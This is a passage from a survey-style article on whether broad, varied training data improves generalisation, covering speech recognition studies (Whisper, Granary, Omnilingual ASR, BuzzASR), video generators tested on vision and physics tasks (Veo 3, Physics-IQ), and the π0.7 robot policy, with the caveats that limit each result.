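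Whisper's error rate was only 16% lower than the narrow model's on a harder set of LibriSpeech recordings, which were similar to that model's training data. It was 70% lower on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers recorded on their own equipment. Whisper still had an error rate of 36.4% on meetings recorded by a distant microphone.

This resembles CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models. Shi and colleagues' warning about the choice of ordinary test also applies here, since only the narrow model had trained on LibriSpeech. But Whisper made fewer errors in absolute terms on all 13 other tests, which matters more to someone choosing a recogniser.

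Whisper had about five times as many parameters as wav2vec 2.0 and 700 times as much transcribed training audio. Its decoder also works as a language model, which this version of wav2vec 2.0 lacked. Radford and colleagues could not tell how much of Whisper's robustness came from the decoder.

Size does not seem to be the main explanation. The smallest Whisper model has 39 million parameters and an error rate of 6.7% on LibriSpeech, yet on the other tests it roughly matched the best model trained on LibriSpeech.

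The amount of audio mattered. Radford and colleagues trained 769-million-parameter models on random samples of different sizes from their collection. The average error rate on 12 English datasets was 30.5% with 3,405 hours of audio, 14.4% with 13,621, 10.9% with 54,486 and 9.9% with the full collection. A broad mixture was therefore not enough by itself, though most of the benefit for English came from the first tenth of the data.

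### Web audio against academic recordings

OpenAI never published Whisper's training data, so outsiders cannot retrain it with part of the data removed. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) built an open substitute from three million hours of English web audio, using Whisper's architecture. Their best large model had an average error rate of 12.6% on 14 tests of short clips, close to the 11.7% to 12.2% of Whisper models of the same size.

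A small model trained on the English audio without any quality filter had an error rate of 37.2%. Repeated lines are a common fault in machine-generated transcripts, and removing those that had them cut the error rate to 22.7%, even though it removed 40% of the audio.

Ngo and colleagues then compared web audio with academic audio, using the same 244-million-parameter model for both. The academic collection combined existing research datasets and contained 113,000 hours of English. They trained models on 113,000, 226,000 and 452,000 hours, which took one, two and four passes through the academic collection. The web models were trained on new audio throughout, so the amount of distinct audio was equal only at 113,000 hours.

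The web-trained models did better on short clips with the two smaller budgets, but at 452,000 hours the gap was only 0.2 points. The academic data had an advantage here because it included training material from several of the tests. Ngo and colleagues therefore looked separately at two tests that were new to both sets of models, CHiME-6 and CORAAL (interviews with African American speakers), and found that the web-trained models made fewer errors on these. The web-trained models also had a bigger advantage on long recordings, probably because the academic collection consisted of short clips.

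Repeating the academic audio probably doesn't explain the result. In another experiment, versions of a 74-million-parameter model were trained on between 50,000 and a million distinct hours of audio, with the total amount of training fixed. The twentyfold increase lowered the error rate by only 2.1 points on short clips and 0.6 points on long recordings.

However, the academic collection was also a mixture of many sources, so this experiment mostly compares two kinds of broad data. Such mixtures can produce very good recognisers. In Ngo and colleagues' tests of short clips, an NVIDIA model trained on a mixture of existing datasets had an average error rate of 11.3%, slightly lower than any version of Whisper, though its training data probably included material from some of the collections used in the tests. Radford and colleagues had found that Whisper beat the same model on all seven of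 their collections of long recordings.

### One source or many

In *Which Data Matter?*, a study from Apple, Aldeneh, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained recognisers from scratch on three single collections and on Granary, a large collection of varied speech with machine-made transcripts. The results allow a comparison between one source and a broad mixture at nearly the same number of hours. The table shows word error rates, in per cent, for models with 107 million parameters, all trained for the same number of steps.

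| Training data | Hours | LibriSpeech | Common Voice | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 961 | 3.2 | 40.4 | 14.9 |
| Common Voice | 1,594 | 12.6 | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| TED talks | 452 | 11.8 | 40.2 | 7.8 |
| Granary, random 1% | about 1,025 | 8.8 | 30.6 | 7.8 |
| Granary, all | 102,458 | 6.7 | 25.4 | 6.5 |

The broad model trained on all of Granary beat each narrow model on speech from outside the narrow model's own collection. It also beat the model trained on TED talks on TED talks themselves, but the other two narrow models still did much better than it on tests from their own collections.

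The 1% sample is more informative, because it has about as much audio as LibriSpeech and less than Common Voice. The model trained on it still beat every narrow model on test sets from outside that narrow model's training data, so the amount of audio cannot explain the whole benefit. This is some of the best evidence in speech for the weak claim that breadth improves scores across more situations. Part of the result on TED talks may be due to similar talks in the broad training data, since Granary is based on YouTube audio and TED posts its talks there.

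Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test across many languages in *Omnilingual ASR*, while developing Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. They left one collection out of training and tested the model on it. For comparison, they trained another model only on MMS-lab, which covers the same languages but consists mostly of clean religious recordings with a handful of speakers per language. The table gives character error rates in per cent.

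| Test collection | MMS-lab only | Many sources, without the test collection | Many sources, including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 6.34 | 4.30 | 3.27 |
| FLEURS (translated sentences read aloud) | 35.72 | 20.95 | 11.95 |
| Common Voice (volunteers' recordings) | 43.35 | 33.46 | 19.57 |

Training on many sources closed 42% to 66% of the gap between the single-source model and the model trained on the test collection. The models had the same size and number of training steps, but those trained on many sources used a larger amount of distinct audio. All of them started from an encoder pretrained on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, which probably included audio from the held-out collections. The table therefore shows how much varied transcribed speech helps a model that already had very broad pretraining.

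Even with this mixture, training on cleaner recordings of a language evidently prepared a model poorly for natural, often noisy speech. Keren and colleagues had commissioned new recordings of such speech, and 13 of the languages in them were already in the other collections. In those 13 languages, a seven-billion-parameter model trained without the new data had a character error rate of 39.5% on the new data, compared with 11.5% for a model trained with it.

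### Which kind of variety helps

A developer with a fixed number of hours of speech can vary the speakers, their accents or both. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of these two factors by fine-tuning a pretrained multilingual model on small amounts of English, Spanish and Mandarin speech. They tested it on accents absent from the fine-tuning data.

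Training on more speakers helped in all three languages. With five hours of American English, going from one speaker to 15 cut the character error rate on foreign accents from 19.8% to 15.6%. In Mandarin, with two and a half hours of speech, going from five speakers to 15 cut the error rate from 60.3% to 39.9%. Adding more recordings of a single American speaker, up to 40 hours, kept reducing errors on American accents, but the error rate on foreign accents stayed near 20%.

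Adding accents while keeping the number of speakers fixed made little difference. The test was fairly weak, though, because at most four of the 15 or 20 speakers had a different accent from the rest. A more even mixture might give another result. For now, the study suggests that differences between individual voices help a model recognise new accents more than a few examples of other accents do.

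Aldeneh and colleagues asked a different question, which was whether a model for one use should train on a whole broad collection at all. They picked 5% of Granary separately for each target, using a small set of recordings from the target as a guide. A pretrained network turned each clip into a vector, and the program repeatedly chose clips with the highest values of

score(x) = λ × max sim(x, y) − (1 − λ) × max sim(x, s)

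Here sim measures how similar two vectors are. The first maximum compares clip x with all the target recordings y, so it rewards relevance. The second compares x with the clips s already chosen, so it penalises repetition. The researchers set λ to 0.7.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that clip A has a similarity of 0.9 to the target and 0.95 to a clip already chosen. Its score is 0.63 − 0.285 = 0.345. Clip B has a similarity of 0.8 to the target and 0.4 to the chosen clips, so its score is 0.56 − 0.12 = 0.44. The program chooses B because A would add little new.

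The best selections combined similarity in the speaker's voice, the speech sounds and the meaning of the words. A model with nine million parameters had an error rate of 12.5% on LibriSpeech, whether it was trained on all of Granary or a random 5% of it. Training on the chosen 5% lowered the rate to 7.9%. Compared with using all of Granary, it also lowered the error rate from 36.6% to 34.0% on Common Voice and from 11.0% to 9.4% on TED talks. For the 107-million-parameter model, the error rate on LibriSpeech fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

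Relevance seems to have mattered more than diversity. When similarity was based on voices, choosing data only for relevance gave an error rate of 10.1% on LibriSpeech, while choosing only for diversity gave 14.0%, worse than a random sample. When similarity was based on meaning, combining the two worked best. Choosing one subset for all three targets usually gave worse results than choosing a separate subset for each. A broad collection is still useful under this approach, partly because a developer can pick suitable material from it. Where plenty of suitable material already exists, training on that may work better still, since the small model trained on LibriSpeech itself had an error rate of 5.2%.

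### One language or many

Whisper's accuracy in a language depended heavily on how much of that language it had trained on. Across languages, the logarithm of the training hours accounted for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the word error rate. Radford and colleagues estimated that the error rate halved with every sixteenfold increase in training data. On that trend, a language with a 40% error rate after 100 hours would need 25,600 hours to reach 10%. Several languages did worse than the trend, including Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, which are distant from the European languages that dominated the training data.

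Adding languages can also make a model worse at recognising the ones it was already trained on, because all the languages compete for the same parameters. Radford and colleagues compared models trained only to transcribe English with models trained on all the languages and tasks, adjusting for the computing power spent on English. Small models did worse when trained on the mixture, but the largest did better, even without the adjustment. Researchers who test only small models could therefore wrongly conclude that breadth doesn't help large ones.

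Keren and colleagues fine-tuned the 317-million-parameter versions of two earlier encoders, XLS-R and MMS, on the same transcribed speech. XLS-R had been pretrained on 436,000 hours of audio in 128 languages, and MMS on 491,000 hours in 1,406. MMS had a much lower character error rate on MMS-lab, at 8.2% against 12.6%, but MMS-lab was part of its pretraining data. On new recordings that Keren and colleagues had commissioned, MMS was only slightly better, at 29.1% against 30.3%. On audiobooks in eight major languages it was slightly worse, at 4.1% against 3.7%. Pretraining on eleven times as many languages thus helped most where the added audio resembled the test audio.

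If languages interfere with one another, a separate model for each might work better than a shared one. *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Whisper separately on 102 languages, using up to 100 hours of speech for each. The new models beat Whisper on 77 of the 102 languages, and the median character error rate fell from 15.5% to 7.6%. These figures use whichever of two fine-tuning methods worked better for each language. Used alone, one method beat Whisper on 65 languages and the other on 69.

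The gains were largest in the languages where Whisper had performed worst. The character error rate in Amharic fell from 191% to 9%. Accuracy in English, French and Dutch improved little or not at all. The error rate in Finnish rose from 1.9% to 29.0%, which Singh and colleagues attributed to unstable training.

Part of the improvement may come from training and testing on recordings from the same two collections, FLEURS and Common Voice. To check this, the researchers trained models for 17 languages on FLEURS alone. These models made about 15% more errors on Common Voice than models trained on both collections. That difference is too small to explain the average 2.8-fold reduction in errors. However, both collections consist largely of people reading sentences aloud, so the check provides little evidence about conversation.

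Singh and colleagues also found direct signs of interference between languages. Whisper nearly always did worse on a language when they fine-tuned it on two languages together than when they fine-tuned it on that language alone. Errors typically rose by about 25%, whether or not the two languages were related.

Some of Whisper's weakness came from a design fitted mainly to English. Its tokenizer uses more than two tokens for each Amharic character. Fine-tuning with the original tokenizer left the error rate at 49%, while the method that reached 9% replaced the tokenizer and also trained the decoder on Amharic text. A better tokenizer might avoid part of this problem in a model that still covers many languages.

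A larger multilingual model can also make up for interference. Meta's seven-billion-parameter recogniser beat the BuzzASR models on 60 of the 102 languages, although its one-billion-parameter version lost to them on 60. Yet Keren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single language improved their own models too. In each of the 11 languages they chose, which had five to ten hours of transcribed speech each, the fine-tuned model beat the all-language model of the same size and type. In six of them, a fine-tuned model with 300 million parameters beat the seven-billion-parameter model.

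None of these single-language models started from scratch, so their success does not count against broad pretraining.

### New languages from a few examples

Keren and colleagues also tested whether a recogniser could learn a language from context. During training, they gave the model several recordings with transcripts in one language, followed by another recording to transcribe. They held 32 languages out of the transcribed training data for testing.

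Without examples, the best model had an average character error rate of 26.3% on these languages. With ten examples in the input, a model trained for this purpose reached 14.4%. Much of the improvement seems to have been in spelling. For the German phrase "was kommt als nächstes", a model without examples wrote "vas komt als nekstes", which is close to how it sounds. The model with examples spelled "was" and "nächstes" correctly.

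Examples similar in meaning to the new recording worked better than random ones, cutting errors by up to 11%. Gaining this ability made the model slightly worse on some collections in familiar languages. This in-context learning is useful but limited, because the model already knew the task and was learning the spelling and sounds of a new language. Its encoder had also probably been trained already on untranscribed speech in many of the 32 languages.

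### Models that generate sound

These experiments all tested models that turn speech into text, so they don't show whether broad data helps models that generate speech, sound effects or music. Variety could easily affect generators differently. Training on noisy recordings helps a recogniser because it learns to ignore the noise, but a generator might learn to reproduce it.

A comparable experiment would train generators of the same size on equal hours of audio, either from one source or from many. Researchers would then ask each generator for a voice, instrument or combination of sounds that they had removed from the training data. They would need listeners to judge the results, because a sentence or melody can be performed well in many ways. They would also have to search the training audio for close copies of the results. The Apple comparison at about 1,000 hours would be a good model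 for the first part, and the work on removing sketches from CLIP's training data would be a good model for the rest.

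## Video: tasks a generator was never trained for

A video generator's one job is to turn a picture or a description into a moving scene. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that learning this job could produce a general vision system, much as learning to continue text produced general language systems. Computer vision still relies on separate programs for finding edges, outlining objects and similar tasks. Because video generators, like language models, are large models trained on web data, the researchers expect them to replace most of these programs once the generators are cheap and reliable enough.

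### Getting an answer in the form of a video

Wiedemer and colleagues mainly tested Veo 3, a generator that Google released in July 2025. They gave it an image as the first frame and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. To test edge detection, they asked for the edges in a photograph to turn into black outlines while everything else faded away. To test maze solving, they asked for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green circle. The model got no worked examples or fine-tuning.

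The researchers generated 18,384 videos. Of these, 744 were Veo 3's attempts at 62 tasks, with 12 attempts per task, and the researchers judged these results themselves. Veo 3 succeeded in all 12 attempts each at sharpening a blurred photograph and showing robot hands opening a jar. It outlined the objects in a photograph in a third of its attempts, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order only once. These rates are rough because most tasks used only one or two images.

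The remaining videos covered seven tasks with larger test sets. On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised model. Part of that gap arose because Veo 3 lost marks for outlining foliage and tyre treads that the human annotators had skipped. On outlining objects, its masks overlapped the correct ones by 0.74 on average. Google's image editor Nano Banana scored 0.73, and the specialised model SAM 2 is better than either. The test was also easy, with one to three large objects in each picture.

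Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%. When asked to complete a random pattern so that the right half of a grid mirrored the left, Veo 3 succeeded on the first attempt between 4% and 68% of the time, depending on how the researchers worded the instruction. On visual analogies, it could usually copy a change of colour or size, but it did worse than guessing on reflections and rotations.

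Google announced the two models only five months apart, and Wiedemer and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that generators will catch up with specialised models. They point out that GPT-3 also trailed fine-tuned models on many tasks. Their forecast may be right, but the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of broad training data, because the comparison between the two video models did not hold size, data or computing power fixed.

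### What ten attempts do to a score

Most of these scores count the best of ten videos. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

One task was to line up the animals in a picture so that a program could count them. There were between one and nine animals, so a random guess is right one time in nine, and ten random guesses include the right number 69% of the time. Veo 3 scored 93% with ten attempts, which is less impressive than it looks because chance alone gives 69%. Veo 2 did about as well as chance.

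By the same formula, a model with a 14% chance of success per attempt would solve 78% of mazes within ten attempts. Veo 3's average success rate per attempt was probably higher, since some mazes are harder than others, but its maze score does not mean that a user who asks once will get a correct path 78% of the time.

For edges and outlines, the researchers also picked the best frame in each video, because Veo 3 often keeps changing the scene after finishing the task. Choosing the best frame and the best attempt requires knowing the right answer. This is a minor problem for mazes, where a program can check whether a path crosses a wall, but someone who wants the edges of a new photograph has no correct answer to compare against. They could take the most common answer across attempts instead, but when this was done on reflections and rotations, the results got worse as the number of attempts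 grew, so Veo 3's mistakes there were systematic.

### Possible help from a language model

Users reach Veo 3 through a Google service in which a language model rewrites the instruction before the generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved some of the tasks, such as a small Sudoku. They treated the whole service as one system, but also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, could not reliably solve three important tasks from the image alone: the mazes, the symmetry puzzles and a robot navigation task.

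This check makes it unlikely that the language model solved those tasks alone, though it might still have helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes when the researchers typed the maze out as text, which means much of Gemini's difficulty was in reading the picture. Sending the original instructions straight to the generator would be a better test.

Even an ordinary prompt can give away part of the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a falling apple, which a generator might produce because it has learned how objects move or because the prompt mentioned falling.

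### What "not explicitly trained for" rules out

Wiedemer and colleagues say Veo 3 was not explicitly trained for these tasks, except for removing noise, which is how this kind of generator works. "Explicitly" refers to the training objective, which did not include, for example, reproducing the correct edge map for a photograph. But web video presumably includes photo-editing tutorials, animated mazes and demonstrations of computer-vision software, and a model trained to generate such clips gets practice at the tasks they show.

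Google has not published Veo 3's training data, so outsiders cannot check how much of this material it contained, though one result hints that it contained some. Veo 3 outlined objects better when the instruction asked for a green background (a score of 0.74) instead of a white one (0.66), and the researchers suggest that green screens in ordinary video may explain the difference.

Veo 3 is less likely to have copied whole answers for the mazes and random patterns, because the researchers generated these themselves. It must have learned something that works on new examples. But it may have learned this from many similar puzzles, which would be the same kind of domain contamination found in CLIP's training data. To find out, Google would have to remove all such puzzles from the training data, retrain the model and test it again.

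### Generators trained only on simulated motion

Researchers can control a generator's training data by training a small one themselves. Kang, Yue and colleagues did this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), using simulated videos of simple objects. Because they could not rule out that existing models had been trained on similar videos, they trained their own from scratch, except for a pretrained component that compresses the frames.

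In the simplest videos, a ball moved sideways at a constant speed. The model saw three frames, enough to work out the speed, and had to generate the rest. In training, the speeds ranged from 1 to 4 units. A 310-million-parameter model trained on three million videos had an average speed error of 0.012 on unseen examples inside the training range. The measuring program's own error was 0.010, so the model's result was nearly perfect. On balls whose speed or size was outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large.

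More data and larger models did not reliably help outside the training range. For a medium-sized model, the error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million. Collisions and falling balls gave similar results.

Another experiment varied the range of speeds while keeping the number of videos at 200,000. When the model was trained on only very slow and very fast balls, it tended to make medium-speed balls speed up or slow down to match one of those groups. Adding some of the missing speeds to the training data improved its predictions for the speeds that were still missing. Broader data clearly helped even with the amount of data fixed, but it did so by filling gaps inside the range. Similarly, Sethi and colleagues' image generators handled unseen circle sizes only between the sizes in their training data.

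Kang and colleagues then tested new combinations of objects, using scenes in which a red ball and four other objects fell and hit one another. They chose the four from eight types, which gives 70 possible combinations, and kept ten of these for testing. Ten people judged whether each video looked physically possible. The table shows the share they judged abnormal.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal, familiar combinations | Abnormal, new combinations |
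|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos rose with the number of combinations, so the experiment does not fully separate variety from quantity. Variety still seems the better explanation, because the model trained on six combinations did almost as well as the others on scenes like those in its training data, which suggests it already had enough videos of them. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced abnormal videos 24% of the time.

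### Copying the nearest training case

The errors outside the range had a pattern. In one test, the researchers trained a model on videos of fast balls moving from left to right and then showed it slow ones, which it tended to speed up. They trained another model on the same videos plus their mirror images, in which the balls moved from right to left. This model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. Imitating the most similar training video could produce this error, whereas applying the rule of constant motion would not.

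To see what counts as similar, Kang and colleagues trained a model on red balls and blue squares and then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a square immediately after the frames the researchers had supplied. A red square became a ball, and the shape changed in this way in all 1,400 tests. In tests of other pairs of attributes, the model was most likely to preserve colour, then size, then speed, and least likely to preserve shape.

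The researchers suspect that this order depends on how many pixels have to change. Recolouring a ball changes nearly every pixel in it, while turning it into a square changes only the corners. When they tested a ring and a solid ball, where changing the shape also changes many pixels, colour no longer always took priority.

A model that imitates its training videos can still sometimes combine events from different ones. One model trained on some videos of two balls colliding and others of a red ball bouncing off a wall could generate a collision followed by a bounce. But when the red ball was missing from the bouncing videos, it sometimes vanished after the collision.

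These were narrow models, so their failures do not show that broad training would fail. The closest test of broad training used Stable Video Diffusion, a generator already trained on internet video. After fine-tuning on the moving balls, its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for a model trained from scratch. Broad pretraining therefore did not help here and may have hurt. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between internet video and plain coloured balls. However, this was one older model on one task, and a larger generator might do better.

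Veo 3 also has trouble with collisions. Wiedemer and colleagues report one failure in which two objects stopped when they collided, then moved together as if something invisible were pushing them. Very broad training data would make such failures rarer even if the model works by imitation, because most requests would be close to something in that data.

### Predicting real experiments

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, which tests whether commercial and open generators can predict real events. The researchers filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They recorded two takes of each from three angles, which gave 396 videos. A generator gets the start of a video and has to produce the next five seconds.

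The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in its pixels and in where, when and how much movement occurs. A score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the real one as a second filming of the same experiment would be. The best of the first models tested scored 29.5, and a model's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found faults in the test itself. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions and 59 contained irrelevant movement. They corrected these and changed the score for each video to

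score = ¼ × [min(1, v₁/r₁) + min(1, v₂/r₂) + min(1, v₃/r₃) + min(1, r₄/v₄)]

The v's compare the generated video with the real one, and the r's compare the two real takes. The first three pairs measure how much the movement overlaps. If the generated movement overlaps the real movement by 0.3 and the two real takes overlap by 0.6, that part of the score is 0.5. The fourth pair measures pixel error, where lower is better, so its ratio is inverted.

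The table gives the corrected scores out of 100 for six models, first with the original prompts and then with prompts rewritten to suit each model.

| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 29.5 from 2025. With the original scoring and prompts, the best of the six models reached 35.4, so progress over more than a year looks modest. However, a single run of OpenAI's Sora 2 in October 2025 scored 42.8 on that scale. By December its score with the same prompts fell to 13.5, and it was still about that low in April 2026. Companies can change a hosted model at any time, so a score may come from a version that no longer exists.

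The scores also depend on more than physics. Sora 2 gained almost 11 points from the rewritten prompts, largely because it stopped moving the camera. The test can penalise a physically possible video for differing from what happened in the filmed experiment.

*Apple-π* (2026) tests whether generators can combine physical laws. They generally did worse when a scene involved several laws in succession than when it involved one. The position and speed at the end of one stage determine how the next begins, so an early mistake carries over. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of tracking objects in realistic footage. Such errors matter to engineers who use generated pictures of intermediate goals to guide robots.

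### Puzzles and plans

Researchers have also tested whether a generator can work through a problem frame by frame. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 problems of 12 kinds, including geometry, counting and reading charts, and made six videos for each. The model could follow a short path with few branches, though not every time, and nearly always failed on long paths with many branches. It found large, distinct objects but missed small ones in cluttered scenes. The researchers judged it "not yet reliable" as a reasoner on its own.

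Newer models do better on some puzzles, but none is dependable. He, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested nine video models in *VGI-Bench* on 27 tasks, such as solving mazes and untying knots. They multiplied a score for reaching the goal by a score for obeying the rules, so a video could not earn full marks if a ball passed through a wall. Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 44.4 and Kling 3.0 with 44.0. Sora 2 scored 36.7, and Veo 3.1, a newer version of the model that Wiedemer and colleagues had tested, scored 32.0.

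The low totals partly reflect how He and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a task only if at least one leading model solved a sample of it and at least one failed, which excluded tasks that they all solved. The ranking is therefore more informative than the totals. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the results.

He and colleagues also found signs that performance depends on the training data. Models broke the rules or produced a collapsing scene more often when a puzzle was a line drawing than when it looked like a photograph. Fine-tuning on a large set of artificial puzzles improved results on realistic ones, but only to the extent that the artificial puzzles covered the skills the realistic ones needed.

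## Robots: one policy for many tasks and machines

A vision-language-action model produces motor commands for a robot, whereas a video generator can show robot hands opening a jar without producing any. The model takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", and outputs a short sequence of movements. In robotics, a policy is any program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next.

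Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text on the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. They adjust the weights to raise the average of

log π(a | o, C)

Here a is the sequence of movements in the recording, o is the camera images and joint readings from just before it, and C is the context, which in most models is only the instruction. This resembles next-word prediction, with movements in place of words.

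### Why robot data is scarce and inconsistent

Whisper's developers could collect 680,000 hours of transcribed audio because people had already put it online. Few people post recordings of a robot's joint commands, so someone usually has to create them by steering a robot through each task by remote control. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) puts AgiBot World Beta, a collection of a million recorded attempts, at nearly 3,000 hours. Open X-Embodiment pools more than two million attempts from many laboratories.

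The recordings are also hard to combine. One robot has two arms and takes its commands as changes in hand position, while another has one arm and takes joint angles, so the same motion appears as different numbers. The cameras are in different places, and some of the people steering the robots are quicker or more careful than others.

Adding varied data can therefore make a robot model worse. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of an earlier model, OpenVLA, got better results after removing DROID, a dataset that its makers had deliberately recorded in hundreds of different scenes.

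### How π0.7 learns from clumsy attempts

The American company Physical Intelligence announced π0.7 in April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a model with about five billion parameters, roughly four billion in a vision-language model from Google and 860 million in a smaller network that generates the movements. The model predicts 50 steps at a time, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then predicts a new sequence.

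The training data came from many kinds of robot, in laboratories and homes. It also included first-person videos of people doing tasks, web data such as questions about pictures, and recordings of earlier models controlling robots. Many of the robot recordings showed failures or clumsy successes, which developers often throw away.

Ai and colleagues say that naive training on such a mixture averages the different strategies. Suppose half the operators steer left around a cup and half steer right. A model trained to minimise squared error would predict the average path, which runs into the cup.

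A model that can represent both paths avoids the collision but still has a problem with quality. If m stands for the manner in which someone did the task, the best prediction without any information about m is a mixture:

p(a | o) = Σₘ p(m | o) × p(a | o, m)

If 70% of the recordings are clumsy, a perfect imitator would be clumsy 70% of the time. If the context includes a label for m, the developers can ask for one term of the sum, such as quick work without mistakes. The model can then learn about objects and situations from the clumsy recordings without doing worse work.

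π0.7's labels give the length of the attempt to the nearest 500 steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the current segment contains a mistake, such as a missed grasp. When the robot is working, the team always asks for a quality of 5 and no mistakes. They set the requested length so that only about 15% of the recorded attempts at that task were shorter. During training they left out some labels at random, so that the model would also work without them.

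The context can also include the next step in words, such as "open the fridge door", and pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. These "subgoal" pictures show details that the words leave out, such as how to grip the handle. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces them while the robot works. The generator had already been trained on web pictures and videos, so it provides a second way for broad visual data to influence the robot.

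### Matching specialists by learning from them

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with specialist models that the company had tuned by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training favours the actions that lead to success. The tasks were folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making espresso and assembling boxes. π0.7 succeeded about as often as the specialists, and it folded more button-up shirts and assembled more boxes per hour.

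This result is good evidence that one model can hold the skills of several specialists. It doesn't show that broad data could have produced those skills without the specialists, which had themselves started from a broad model. π0.7's training data included recordings of the specialists practising. When the team left out all recordings of models controlling robots, π0.7 did significantly worse on each of these tasks, especially in speed. It also did worse when they kept the recordings but removed the labels.

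### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

To test transfer between robots, the team had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, using subgoal pictures. The team had collected its shirt-folding data mostly with small, light two-armed robots and had none from the UR5e arms, which are longer, heavier industrial machines.

For comparison, ten of the most experienced operators each made three attempts to fold a shirt with these arms, without a warm-up. They had an average of 375 hours of practice with all the robots but had never used these arms for this task.

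| | Average progress through the task | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators, 30 attempts | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |

The paper does not give the number of attempts behind π0.7's 80%. The human figure does not match a whole number of successes in 30 attempts, since 24 would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. A success rate of 80% in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%, so the people could be clearly better or worse than the model. Robot studies usually run fewer than 15 trials per task, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

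Even so, a success rate near 80% with no folding data from that robot is impressive. The model also did more than replay the motions in its training data. Operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

This is recombination, because the training data contained shirt folding on one robot and other tasks on the UR5e arms. The company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, had also managed some transfer. They and π0.7 all did well at setting a table, a task whose training data came from several kinds of robot. The models differed more when the new robot was less like the old one. When the team moved a shirt-bagging task from a small two-armed robot to a single large arm, π0.7 did much better than its predecessors.

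### The air fryer

*π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement accompanying the paper, describes a test in which a robot had to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Told only to load the potato, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task.

π0.7 did much better when a person coached it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The team then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give these instructions. With that model in place of the human coach, the robot did roughly as well, and nobody had to steer it by remote control. But a person had supplied the plan for the task, so π0.7's contribution was the ability to carry out each step with an unfamiliar appliance.

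The wording of the instructions greatly affected the success rate. One of the researchers said in an interview, quoted in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks*, that an early version of the test had a success rate of 5%, which rose to 95% after half an hour spent improving the explanation. That figure does not appear in the paper, but it suggests that a single success rate for a new task may depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

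The team also searched the training data for air fryers and found two home recordings of a robot closing one, as well as some material in DROID. They described these as quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees about the DROID material. In that clip, a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to opening one and putting in a potato.

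A handful of recordings in such a large collection would not normally teach a robot a task, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. But the test was not far outside the training data. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the data may include related skills under other labels or as incidental parts of other tasks, and that nobody can say for certain which tasks are new. They argue that "remixing" familiar skills is what compositional generalisation means. This is a fair description of recombination, but it gives no reason to expect success on a task that requires skills missing from the data.

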